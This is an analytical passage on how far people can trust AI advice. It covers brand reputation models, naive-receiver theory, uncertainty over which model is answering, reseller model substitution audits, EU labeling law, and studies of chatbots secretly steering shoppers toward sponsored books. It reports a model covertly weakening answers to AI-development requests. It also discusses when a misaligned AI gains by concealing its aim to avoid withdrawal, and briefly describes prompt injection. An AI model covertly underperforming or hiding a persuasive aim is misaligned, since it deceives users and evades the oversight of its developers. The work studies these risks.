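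## Trust in branded AI products

A homeowner who has dealt with too few roofs to measure an AI's bias still has to decide how far to trust it, and often she knows little about it except its name. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 44% of Americans use ChatGPT, 24% use Gemini and 6% use Claude. Companies have used each name for a series of models, so a user's trust in the name may rest on her experience with a model she no longer uses.

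### Why a name can be evidence

Economists call selling several products under one name umbrella branding. Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, explains how it can inform buyers about the quality of an experience good, a product they can judge only by using it. A firm that puts an established name on a new product risks the old product's reputation, which works like a bond that the firm forfeits if it breaks its promise, because buyers who find the new product bad may conclude that both are.

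Suppose a company's reputation is worth £50 million, and it could make £5 million by selling a bad AI tax adviser under its brand until customers noticed. If customers were sure to notice, the company would lose far more than it gained, so the brand would be evidence that the tax adviser is good. But if there were only a 5% chance that they would ever notice, the expected loss would be £2.5 million, and selling the bad product would be profitable.

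Rasmusen (2016) describes a study of failed new products launched under existing brand names. After the failures, existing customers bought less of the original product. But Hakenes and Peitz show in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* that a shared name doesn't guarantee quality, because the firm may sometimes choose to make bad products.

Buyers can also learn from a bond only what the firm knows. Rasmusen places Wernerfelt's model among those in which a firm is committed to high quality and has to convince buyers of it. A company that wrongly believes its new AI model is aligned will put its name on it as confidently as a company that is right.

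*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) studies groups whose members share a reputation. Outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they also judge members by how the group has behaved. Newcomers therefore inherit some of the trust or suspicion their predecessors earned. In a 1993 version of the paper, Tirole applies this to a firm. Someone buying a car doesn't know who built it, but the firm may find out who does bad work and fire them.

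Suppose that of every 100 people the firm hires, 80 always do good work, 10 always do bad work, and 10 do good work only if bad work could lose them a job worth keeping. If the firm catches and fires bad workers often enough that they last a fifth as long as the others, they make up 2 of every 92 staff, and about 98% of its products are good. If it can't tell who does bad work, it fires nobody, the 10 who worked well only to keep their jobs stop making an effort, and only 80% of its products are good.

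An AI company's models are in a similar position to the workers. A new model starts with trust that earlier models earned, and the company can withdraw the new model if it misbehaves. Whether this trust is deserved depends on how well the company can tell good models from bad ones.

### Twenty releases without a known betrayal

The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, gives a rough estimate of how much trust a new model should inherit from its brand. If something has happened in s out of n cases, and every underlying rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it happens in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For a brand with 20 releases and no known betrayal, the chance that the next release will betray its users is therefore 1 in 22. A shop owner who accepted this figure could rely on the new model's advice about a lease as long as her possible loss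 was no more than 21 times her possible gain.

The estimate assumes that any betrayal would have come to light. Suppose instead that each misaligned release had only a probability d of being exposed. If a fraction r of releases are misaligned, the chance of seeing 20 apparently clean ones is (1 − dr)²⁰. Averaging over the possible values of r, with more weight on those that make the clean record likelier, gives these estimates:

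| Chance that a misaligned release would be exposed (d) | Chance that the next release is misaligned | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 22 | 22 × the gain |
| 50% | 1 in 11 | 11 × the gain |
| 10% | about 1 in 3 | 3 × the gain |
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 2 × the gain |

The estimate in the last row is pessimistic because the rule starts from an even chance of misalignment. If misaligned releases never came to light, someone who started at 1 in 10 would stay at 1 in 10, no matter how many apparently clean releases she counted.

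The next model must also resemble the earlier ones. If the company has changed its training methods so much that only its last three releases are a guide to the next, the estimate is 1 in 5. A more capable model may also have chances to profit from a lie that its predecessors never had.

Counting known betrayals can favour a company that doesn't look for them. A company that examines its models closely and reports one betrayal in 20 releases gets an estimated betrayal rate of 2 in 22, twice that of a company with as many releases that has never looked. Users need to know how hard each company searched, which they can't learn from a brand name alone.

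### Suspecting the company without suspecting the model

A user might suspect an AI of serving any of three interests besides her own. The company that made it wants her money and attention. An operator, a business that builds its own product on the company's model, may have instructed the AI to favour certain goods, as with sponsored recommendations. Or the model may have picked up aims in training that neither business intended.

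Suspecting a company's commercial motives and suspecting its AI of having its own aims are reasons to doubt different advice. Someone who suspects the company's motives will be wary when its AI recommends the premium subscription, and someone using a retailer's assistant will be wary of its product recommendations. Neither has a reason to doubt the AI when it says that a lease is good or that a safeguard is unnecessary. If the model has aims of its own, they may affect that advice, and the company may be as unaware of this as its customers.

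Many Americans distrust AI companies. About six in ten adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In a June 2026 CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. Even so, half of adults use chatbots, and a fifth have used them for medical advice.

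Trust also varies by brand and by country. According to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States over the year. xAI fell furthest, by 5.5 points, while Gemini gained six. But trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose in nearly every market the company tracked, and the distrust was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. An argument that assumes the public is suspicious of AI may therefore hold for Americans but not for most of the world.

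Critics can also challenge a brand directly. Suppose well-known researchers signed a public statement calling an AI company unsafe. Readers who believed it would have a reason to distrust the company's judgement, but they wouldn't learn from it whether the company's model has aims of its own, or which of the model's advice those aims would distort.

There is less survey evidence that people suspect the models themselves. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a September 2025 survey of American adults, 47% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has no intentions, 37% said it has some, and 16% were unsure. Only 353 people answered that question, so the margin of error was 6.8 points. The 37% presumably includes people who think the assistant intends to help them, so the share who suspect hidden aims could be much smaller.

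Smaller studies suggest why. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people how far chatbots are responsible for their own actions. The most common explanation, at 39%, was that chatbots are programmed code without agency. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) found that people judge an AI's social intelligence mainly by what they can observe, such as whether it responds to emotions and seems pleasant, and much less by assuming it has intentions.

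People can distrust what AI produces without suspecting its aims. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, but someone who expects honest mistakes would give the same answer. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that only 28.9% of respondents thought generative AI could operate in the public's best interest, and interpreted this as a belief that AI has limited agency. In the same survey, 40% considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% considered it that risky for themselves.

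Premise 3* holds only if most people who act on a misaligned AI's advice think the system is probably biased and are roughly right about how. None of these surveys measured exactly that. Together they suggest that many people doubt AI's accuracy and its makers' motives, but fewer have a definite suspicion about the system's own aims.

### Listeners who think the speaker has no interests

Economists have studied listeners much like the 47% who think their assistant has no intentions. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds naive receivers to Crawford and Sobel's model. These receivers take the sender's message at face value, while the others know the sender's bias and recognize the exaggeration.

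Suppose 100 homeowners ask the same AI what their repairs should cost, and the AI's goal is for them to overspend by £1,000 on average. If all of them are naive and take its estimates at face value, it adds £1,000 to each estimate. If only 25 are naive, it adds £4,000 to each. The other 75 subtract the £4,000 and spend the right amount, while the naive 25 each overspend by £4,000, so the average overspend is still £1,000. With 10 naive homeowners, the AI adds £10,000.

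In general, the sender exaggerates by b/α, where b is its bias and α is the share of naive receivers. If the scale has no upper limit, the sender gets exactly the average response it wants, however small α is. It can therefore push its audience in its own direction on average even when most of them know its bias, which it can't do in the standard model, where everyone knows it. The wariness of the majority also leaves the remaining naive receivers worse off, because the sender exaggerates more when fewer receivers are naive.

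Some people slightly discount every estimate as a precaution, without working out how the sender will respond. Kartik and colleagues also model these partly naive receivers, and in their model the sender responds by exaggerating more.

Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, consider a scale with a maximum, like the one for roof damage. When the bias is small enough, the sender can inflate its reports in the same way for the less damaged roofs, but for the worst ones it reaches the top of the scale and its messages become vague. A sophisticated homeowner learns more than she would if everyone were sophisticated, because the sender holds back to avoid misleading a naive listener too far.

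Teaching the public about the sender's bias therefore increases the losses of those who remain naive, because with fewer naive receivers the sender reveals the truth over a smaller range. So Ottaviani and Squintani see advantages in reducing the bias itself, for example by cutting the ties between experts and the interest groups that sponsor them. That works for a known conflict of interest, but not for a misaligned AI's aim that nobody has discovered.

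They also find that a receiver who is certain to be naive does better than one who is certain to be sophisticated. For small biases, this agrees with the roof example, in which the trusting homeowner lost less than the well-informed one. But when the bias exceeds about 0.33, a receiver does worse by believing the AI than by ignoring it, and the credibility argument is about large biases.

Both models assume that sophisticated receivers know the bias, but a wary user of a misaligned AI may not know it. If she thinks the bias is equally likely to point up or down, she has no reason to adjust the AI's estimate in either direction, so she acts on the same figure as her naive neighbour. The AI then doesn't need to exaggerate beyond its own bias, because everyone in the town follows its estimates.

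### Rating an AI's motives after a short conversation

People can distrust AI companies in a survey and still trust the AI they are talking to. In a November 2026 experiment, Maier, Wong and colleagues told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, 2026). Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. The researchers told participants which kind of adviser they had. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers.

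Participants rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 on average and the human advisers' at 4.35, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. One of the four statements in this measure was that the adviser was loyal and "had motives that were in my best interest". Participants had no special evidence about the AI's motives, and their conversations with it lasted about four minutes on average.

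Participants may have been rewarding effort. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from a human adviser, and gave more facts and reasons. Among people the AI advised, those who thought its advice was better also tended to rate it as more trustworthy. The AI also affirmed the participant's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People who felt that their adviser, human or AI, agreed with them were less likely to think the adviser had tried to manipulate them.

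Yet despite its higher ratings, the AI didn't clearly influence donations. People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is only weak reassurance, because the researchers hadn't given the AI an aim to pursue. When AI and human advisers suggested an amount, both suggested about £36. The experiment therefore shows that people readily credit an AI with good motives, but it didn't test what happens when an AI with bad motives uses that trust.

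In January, Maynard (2026) had proposed a possible explanation for such trust in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*. He starts from the view, close to Mercier's, that people constantly check what they hear for reasons to doubt it. He hypothesizes that conversational AI may give them too few. Fluent explanations, patient help and an apparent lack of self-interest are evidence of a human adviser's knowledge and goodwill because they are hard for a person to provide, but an AI produces them easily. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because the AI really is fluent and helpful, but these qualities don't provide the same information about it.

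The most important factor here is that an assistant seems to have nothing to gain. People discount an advertisement partly because they can see what the advertiser wants. An assistant earns no visible commission, and users turn to it for help, so they may never ask what it wants. Maynard also suggests that people may leave the checking to the AI, by asking it whether an argument is sound or a source is reliable.

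The hypothesis is untested, as Maynard acknowledges. He expects the effect to be weaker when people have been warned about an AI, know the subject well, compare several sources or face a decision they know is important. People learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century, and might likewise learn to be warier of AI. He speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and are confident they can spot its mistakes, but grants that experience could equally make them better judges.

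Maynard assumes that language models have no interests, and he leaves deliberately manipulative AI out of his analysis. If a model did have its own aims, its apparent disinterest would be a false signal, and nothing in his proposed mechanism would help users tell it from an honest one.

### Companies with a name to protect

Defenders of the credibility argument could reply that users don't need to detect misalignment themselves, because the company will do it for them. The company has a motive, since a scandal about one model could damage every product that carries its name. It also has staff, test results and training records that no customer could match, and it can retire a bad model far more easily than a car maker can replace its workforce.

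People have good reason to trust established AI products in many respects. If an assistant invents court cases or insults customers, people complain, and the company can find the fault and train it away. A brand that has lasted for years probably has fewer such faults than a new one.

The incentive is weaker for faults that would rarely come to light. In the tax-adviser example, the company has a £50 million reputation and a 5% chance of being exposed, so its expected loss is £2.5 million. It therefore has little commercial reason to spend £5 million looking for the fault, even if its users stand to lose far more.

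A conscientious company might spend the money anyway and still miss a hidden aim. Tirole notes that if a firm couldn't observe its workers' individual conduct at all, it couldn't build a reputation for high quality. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models, of which 80 are sound, 10 have a fault that its tests detect and 10 have a hidden aim that its tests miss. It rejects the 10 that fail and puts its name on the other 90. Models with a hidden aim made up 10% of the candidates, but they make up about 11% of the models that carry the company's name.

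A valuable brand also gives the company a reason to develop better tests, and a test that caught half of the hidden aims would bring the share down to about 6%. But customers would need some way to know that the test worked. Until a model with a hidden aim does something that people notice, a company whose tests catch half of these models has the same clean public record as a company whose tests catch none.

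## Uncertainty over which system is speaking

An AI brand's track record helps a customer judge a message only if that brand's model wrote it. She may be reading a stranger's post that an AI wrote, or using a shop's assistant that runs on a model the shop doesn't name. Even if she knows how far to trust one system, she can misjudge a message because she doesn't know which system wrote it.

### One answer in twenty from an unknown model

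Suppose the shop owner's trust in the AI model she has chosen is 0.99, so its advice about a lease can justify risking up to 100 times the possible gain. She then learns that 5% of the answers come from some other model, but not which ones. She knows nothing about the other model and gives it a trust level of 0.5. Her overall trust is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9655,

and her limit on stakes falls to 1/(1 − 0.9655), or about 29.

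The limit falls this far because it depends on how much doubt she has, and most of the doubt now comes from the unknown model. Her chosen model contributes 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095, while the unknown one contributes 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. More evidence that her chosen model is aligned would therefore help her only a little:

| Share of answers from the unknown model | Largest loss worth risking | Largest loss if she were certain of her chosen model |
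|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 × the gain | no limit |
| 1% | 67 × the gain | 200 × the gain |
| 5% | 29 × the gain | 40 × the gain |
| 20% | 9 × the gain | 10 × the gain |

It would help her much more to know which model wrote each answer. She could then risk 100 times the gain on nineteen answers in twenty, and only twice the gain on the remaining one. If she never hears about the second model, she will keep risking 100 times the gain on all of them.

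### Who gets the blame

Doubt about the source also protects a model that lies. Suppose the owner discovers that an answer praised a bad lease, and that neither model makes honest mistakes. If she knew that her chosen model had written the answer, her trust in that model would fall from 0.99 to 0. If she had instead started with a 5% chance that the unknown model wrote it, the unknown model would now be the more likely source, by odds of 0.025 to 0.0095, and her trust in her chosen model would fall only to about 0.72.

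She should still be much more careful, because her limit for the next answer is a little over 3 times the gain. But a misaligned model keeps some influence when it would otherwise have lost all of it, and it may be able to lie again about something small. In the charity example, the threat of dismissal after a single lie kept the AI honest for three months. That threat is weaker if the charity can't be sure which system lied.

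The same confusion also reduces trust in an aligned model. Even if the unknown model told the lie, the owner's trust in her chosen model drops to 0.72. A company whose model did lie can suggest that a reseller swapped the model or that somebody tampered with the model's instructions, and customers may have no way to check.

### AI text that seems to come from a person

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that they used dozens of accounts. Some posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch,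 2025).

The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their views. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters. They also wrote that users "never raised concerns" that an AI might have written the comments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Some readers may have had suspicions and kept quiet, and the invented life stories may explain part of the AI's success. But a reader who gave weight to a trauma counsellor's experience was relying on experience that didn't exist, and if she considered the counsellor's motives, she was considering those of an invented person instead of the AI that wrote the comment.

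People are poor at spotting AI text even when asked to. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed Americans policy arguments written by an AI. Among those told nothing about the author, 39% thought a human had written the text, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

A person can also pass on an AI's words without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a minister's aide presents an AI's summary of a long report at a meeting. The minister trusts the aide at 0.99. If she knew that an AI she trusts at 0.9 had chosen which findings to include, she would need both of them to be reliable, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. Her limit would then be about 9 times the gain, rather than the 100 times suggested by her trust in the aide alone. Watching the aide for signs of dishonesty won't help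 her, because he believes what he is telling her.

### Personas and hidden instructions

Operators often give an AI company's model a new name and personality. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows this. It also allows Claude to withhold which model a product runs on, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A user can therefore know that a shop's assistant is an AI but not which company's record to judge it by.

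Asking a model to identify itself often doesn't establish which system is speaking. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues at Berkeley gave three models from companies other than Meta the instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI". The models generally followed the instruction, though some occasionally contradicted it. Without it, they named their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about details such as model size were right.

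Even when a user has correctly identified the model, an operator may have given it instructions she can't see. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler hidden instruction in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform that 3,160 American voters used for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot, when talking with some of these voters, to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

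The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One conversation with a chatbot that openly argued the case moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The chatbot with the hidden instruction mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people the chatbot did try to persuade moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is less persuasive than a sustained argument.

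This is good evidence that a restrained hidden instruction has little effect on political opinions, but weaker evidence that people discount what such a chatbot tells them. Participants rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one but trusted it about as much. The main obstacle to influencing them was getting the subject into the conversation. The shop owner brings up the lease herself and asks for a verdict, so that obstacle wouldn't protect her.

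Outsiders can also redirect an AI, even if its developer and operator have done nothing dishonest. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, and an AI that reads it for a user may follow them. Suppose the owner's AI reads ten web pages about the lease, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing an instruction that makes the AI recommend signing. The chance that at least one does is about 5%. Her limit falls from 100 to about 17, because the hijacked AI recommends the lease however bad it is.

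### Requests that go to another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that block some requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered most of the blocked requests, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The safeguards check search results and files as well as the user's message, so text the user didn't type can cause a switch between models.

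Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch between models. That is close to the shares in the lease example, but here the user learns from the notice which model answered.

Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing cutting-edge AI models, without telling users. Anthropic had disclosed this restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. The day after the release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers had protested within hours, and that the company had apologised and decided to make the restriction visible.

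An average substitution rate of 0.03% hardly matters across all users. Even if the affected answers deserved no trust, the owner's limit would fall only from 100 to 97. But the average can be a poor guide for a particular user. Someone who builds systems for training AI models might have received weakened answers to a large share of her questions.

### Audits of what AI services supply

Some sellers have a financial reason to secretly substitute a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models at lower prices or in countries where the developers don't. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, and they tested eight models on each of three popular services.

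For their main test, a fingerprint, Zhang and colleagues sent each service a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers resembled those of a different model from the one advertised. For example, two services sold access to GPT-5 but returned answers that looked like those of a small open model, GLM-4-9B. When the researchers tried the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the dishonest ones, so errors in the method are unlikely to explain most of the 11 mismatches.

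All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet their version scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The audit covers only three resellers, of a kind that developers prohibit. Of the 17 such services Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by people who hadn't clearly disclosed who they were. The audit gives no reason to think that the official ChatGPT or Gemini apps secretly swap models.

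A seller who substitutes only some answers is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. The auditor collects a batch of answers and measures how surprising each would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest services use different settings, which tend to make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the auditor corrects for that shift before counting the answers that still look odd.

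On 26 services that the researchers considered honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 7% of the time. To measure detection, they also mixed in answers from other models, using 200 requests in each of 16 set-ups. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the median chance of detection was 99%. When the share was 5%, as in the lease example, the median was about 55%, with a range from almost zero to 96%. In one set-up, the test almost never detected a 10% share of answers from the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests.

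The test requires running a local copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on models that developers keep private. It also gives one result for a whole batch of answers, so the owner can't tell which model wrote the one about her lease. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest seller could recognise likely test questions and send those to the real model. They suggest hardware that can prove which model is running, but the seller would have to agree to install it.

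### Silent updates

A company can also change the model behind a name without telling anyone. Goldman reports that Anthropic received many complaints earlier in 2026 after quietly changing its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that programmers thought had made it worse. They noticed because their work suffered, and might have missed a change in the model's aims that didn't affect its performance.

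An update makes a user's own experience less useful as evidence. Suppose the owner's trust in a model rose from 0.9 to 0.99 after a long run of good advice. If there is a one-in-five chance that the company has since replaced the model, and her trust in a new one would start at 0.9, her limit falls from 100 times the gain to about 36 times. If the company announced each update, she would at least know when to start judging the model afresh.

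### Does an "AI-generated" label change persuasion?

Labels can tell readers that an AI wrote a text that would otherwise pass as human. Gallegos and colleagues tested whether such labels change how persuasive a text is. Each of 1,601 people read an argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Most of those given a label believed it. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, with no statistically significant differences between the three groups.

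Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, repeated the test with live conversations in which a chatbot argued for a policy to 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 with a prominent one in the European Union's design. The label added little information, because 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI.

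A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and a requirement to hide its goal. This group's opinions moved by only 6.3 points. The chatbot was identical in all three groups, so the difference came from what participants knew about its purpose.

These results fit the lease example. Labeling the advice as AI-written would change the owner's limit only if she trusted AIs more or less than people. The label could raise her limit if she thinks, like the participants who rated ChatGPT above human advisers, that an AI is more likely to advise her in her own interest.

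ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes a study in which an AI label made people trust true posts about science less and false ones more.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, according to the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU had recently postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

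Article 50 also covers text that reaches people indirectly. Providers must mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) explains that the Commission's guidelines also require marks on AI summaries, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, a machine-readable mark won't help the minister if her aide reads the summary aloud.

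China also requires labels on AI-generated content, and members of the US Congress introduced bills with similar aims in 2023. Such rules could help people on a forum like ChangeMyView learn that the trauma counsellor is an AI. They are less useful to someone who has opened a chatbot and already knows it is an AI. Article 50 requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't require disclosure of the model's name or instructions.

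The guidelines go a little further for AI agents, which must also disclose whom they are acting for. If an agent negotiated a lease for the shop owner, the landlord would learn that it was an AI and that it represented her, which would give him a fair idea of its bias. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose requiring companies to also disclose the purpose and instructions of persuasive chatbots, and acknowledge that this disclosure could mislead because it depends on what the company reports. A company can report the instructions it wrote, but if the agent had also picked up an aim of its own in training, the company could leave that out in good faith. Both the owner and the landlord would then be misinformed about whose interests the agent was serving.

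## Whether people notice an AI's hidden objective

People wouldn't need labels or disclosure rules if they could tell from a conversation that an AI was pursuing its own aim. To test whether they can, researchers have given chatbots a hidden objective, an aim the chatbot pursues without telling the user.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked as sponsored a random fifth of the titles each person saw.

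Some participants used a search engine that put sponsored titles at the top of each page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. It came in four versions:

- a neutral chatbot, which showed sponsored books first but described every book in the same way
- a persuading chatbot, with instructions to steer people towards sponsored books
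- a labeled chatbot, which persuaded in the same way but put "Sponsored" labels on the books it promoted, after a warning that it would promote some
- a concealing chatbot, with instructions to persuade people without letting them notice

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the named books that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

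| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labeled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealing chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but people whose chatbot tried to persuade them picked sponsored books at nearly three times the rate of people who used search. The five models were about equally persuasive.

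Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuading one changed the choices of at least 34 people in every 100. Only 22 in 100 noticed any bias, so at least 12 in 100 must have changed their choice without noticing, and the true number is probably much higher. Most people who missed the promotion had noticed nothing at all. Those who noticed something identified which books the chatbot favoured with 80% accuracy.

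### What an impression of bias is worth

Some people suspect bias whatever system they use. About one in nine reported it after using search or the neutral chatbot, and those who had used search did little better than chance at naming the sponsored books. Whether someone suspects bias is therefore weak evidence of whether the system is biased.

Suppose a shopper is 90% sure that her chatbot is neutral, and the only alternative is that it is the concealing kind. If she notices no bias, her confidence should rise only to 90.4%, because 89% of people with a neutral chatbot notice no bias, as do 85% of people with a concealing one. If she notices a bias, her confidence should fall only to about 87%.

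Using the chatbot more often wouldn't necessarily help a user detect a hidden objective. If her chance of becoming suspicious stayed the same in each session, she would have a 79% chance of suspecting a concealing chatbot at least once in ten sessions, but also a 68% chance of suspecting a neutral one. To learn more, she would have to track which products made her suspicious and see whether they had anything in common.

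### The cost of concealment

The instruction to conceal roughly halved detection accuracy, and the share of people who noticed any bias was no longer significantly higher than with search. But it also cut sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%, which removed about half of the persuading chatbot's gain over random choice.

The transcripts suggest why. The persuading chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, while the concealing chatbot wrote only 29 more. The concealing chatbot also linked sponsored books to the shopper's tastes less often, and it largely stopped giving the other books perfunctory descriptions. Conversations were more likely to end with the shopper choosing a sponsored book when the chatbot had described the others flatly or attached warnings to them. Salvi and colleagues found that such differences accounted for over 90% of the influence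 lost through concealment. The chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. But it's plausible that the uneven treatment swayed some shoppers and was also what others noticed.

The concealing chatbot lost influence because it held back, which gave some protection even to shoppers who suspected nothing and so didn't discount what it told them. The credibility argument leaves out this protection.

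The protection works only if the persuader has a reason to avoid notice. In 100 conversations, a persuader that conceals its bias loses about 20 sponsored choices and prevents about 8 people from noticing. Concealment is therefore worthwhile only if the persuader would lose more than about 2.7 sponsored choices for each person who notices. A shop that will never see its customers again might not conceal its bias. A misaligned AI that expects its developer to withdraw it if enough users complain has a much stronger reason to accept the smaller influence. Even with concealment, people made the sponsored choice 40.7% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance.

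A company might not discover a chatbot's hidden objective quickly by counting complaints. If every participant who noticed a bias complained, the concealing chatbot would receive about 15 complaints per 100 users and the search engine about 12. The company would need roughly 2,000 users of each to be reasonably confident of a difference that small. It would learn faster by asking which books people were complaining about. Among participants who reported a bias, 68% of the books named by users of the concealing chatbot were sponsored, compared with 24% for users of the search engine.

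Exactly how much influence a chatbot loses by concealing its aim is uncertain. Salvi and colleagues tested the persuading chatbot in January 2026 and the concealing one in February, so the two groups may have differed slightly. The models also had only a general instruction to be subtle and no chance to learn from earlier sales. A model that had practised on thousands of shoppers might be able to hide its aim while losing less influence.

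### The label and the debriefing

Salvi and colleagues predicted that warning people and labeling the sponsored books would reduce the chatbot's influence. Sponsored choices fell by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the warning and labels may have helped moderately or not at all.

Everyone in this group had been warned, but only 40% said they had noticed a bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that open promotion didn't count as bias. The label identified the sponsored books but didn't explain how the chatbot would argue for them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people a chatbot's instructions, which described its tactics as well as its goal, halved its influence.

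Participants could also give up their book for a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, including the group with the labeled chatbot. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by 1.2 points with search, though the drop with search was not significant.

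The fall of 5 points is larger than it sounds, because most people had already taken the dollar. After talking to the persuading chatbot, 152 people had kept a book. Of these, 26 switched to the dollar, while 5 people who had taken the dollar switched to a book, a net drop of about one keeper in seven.

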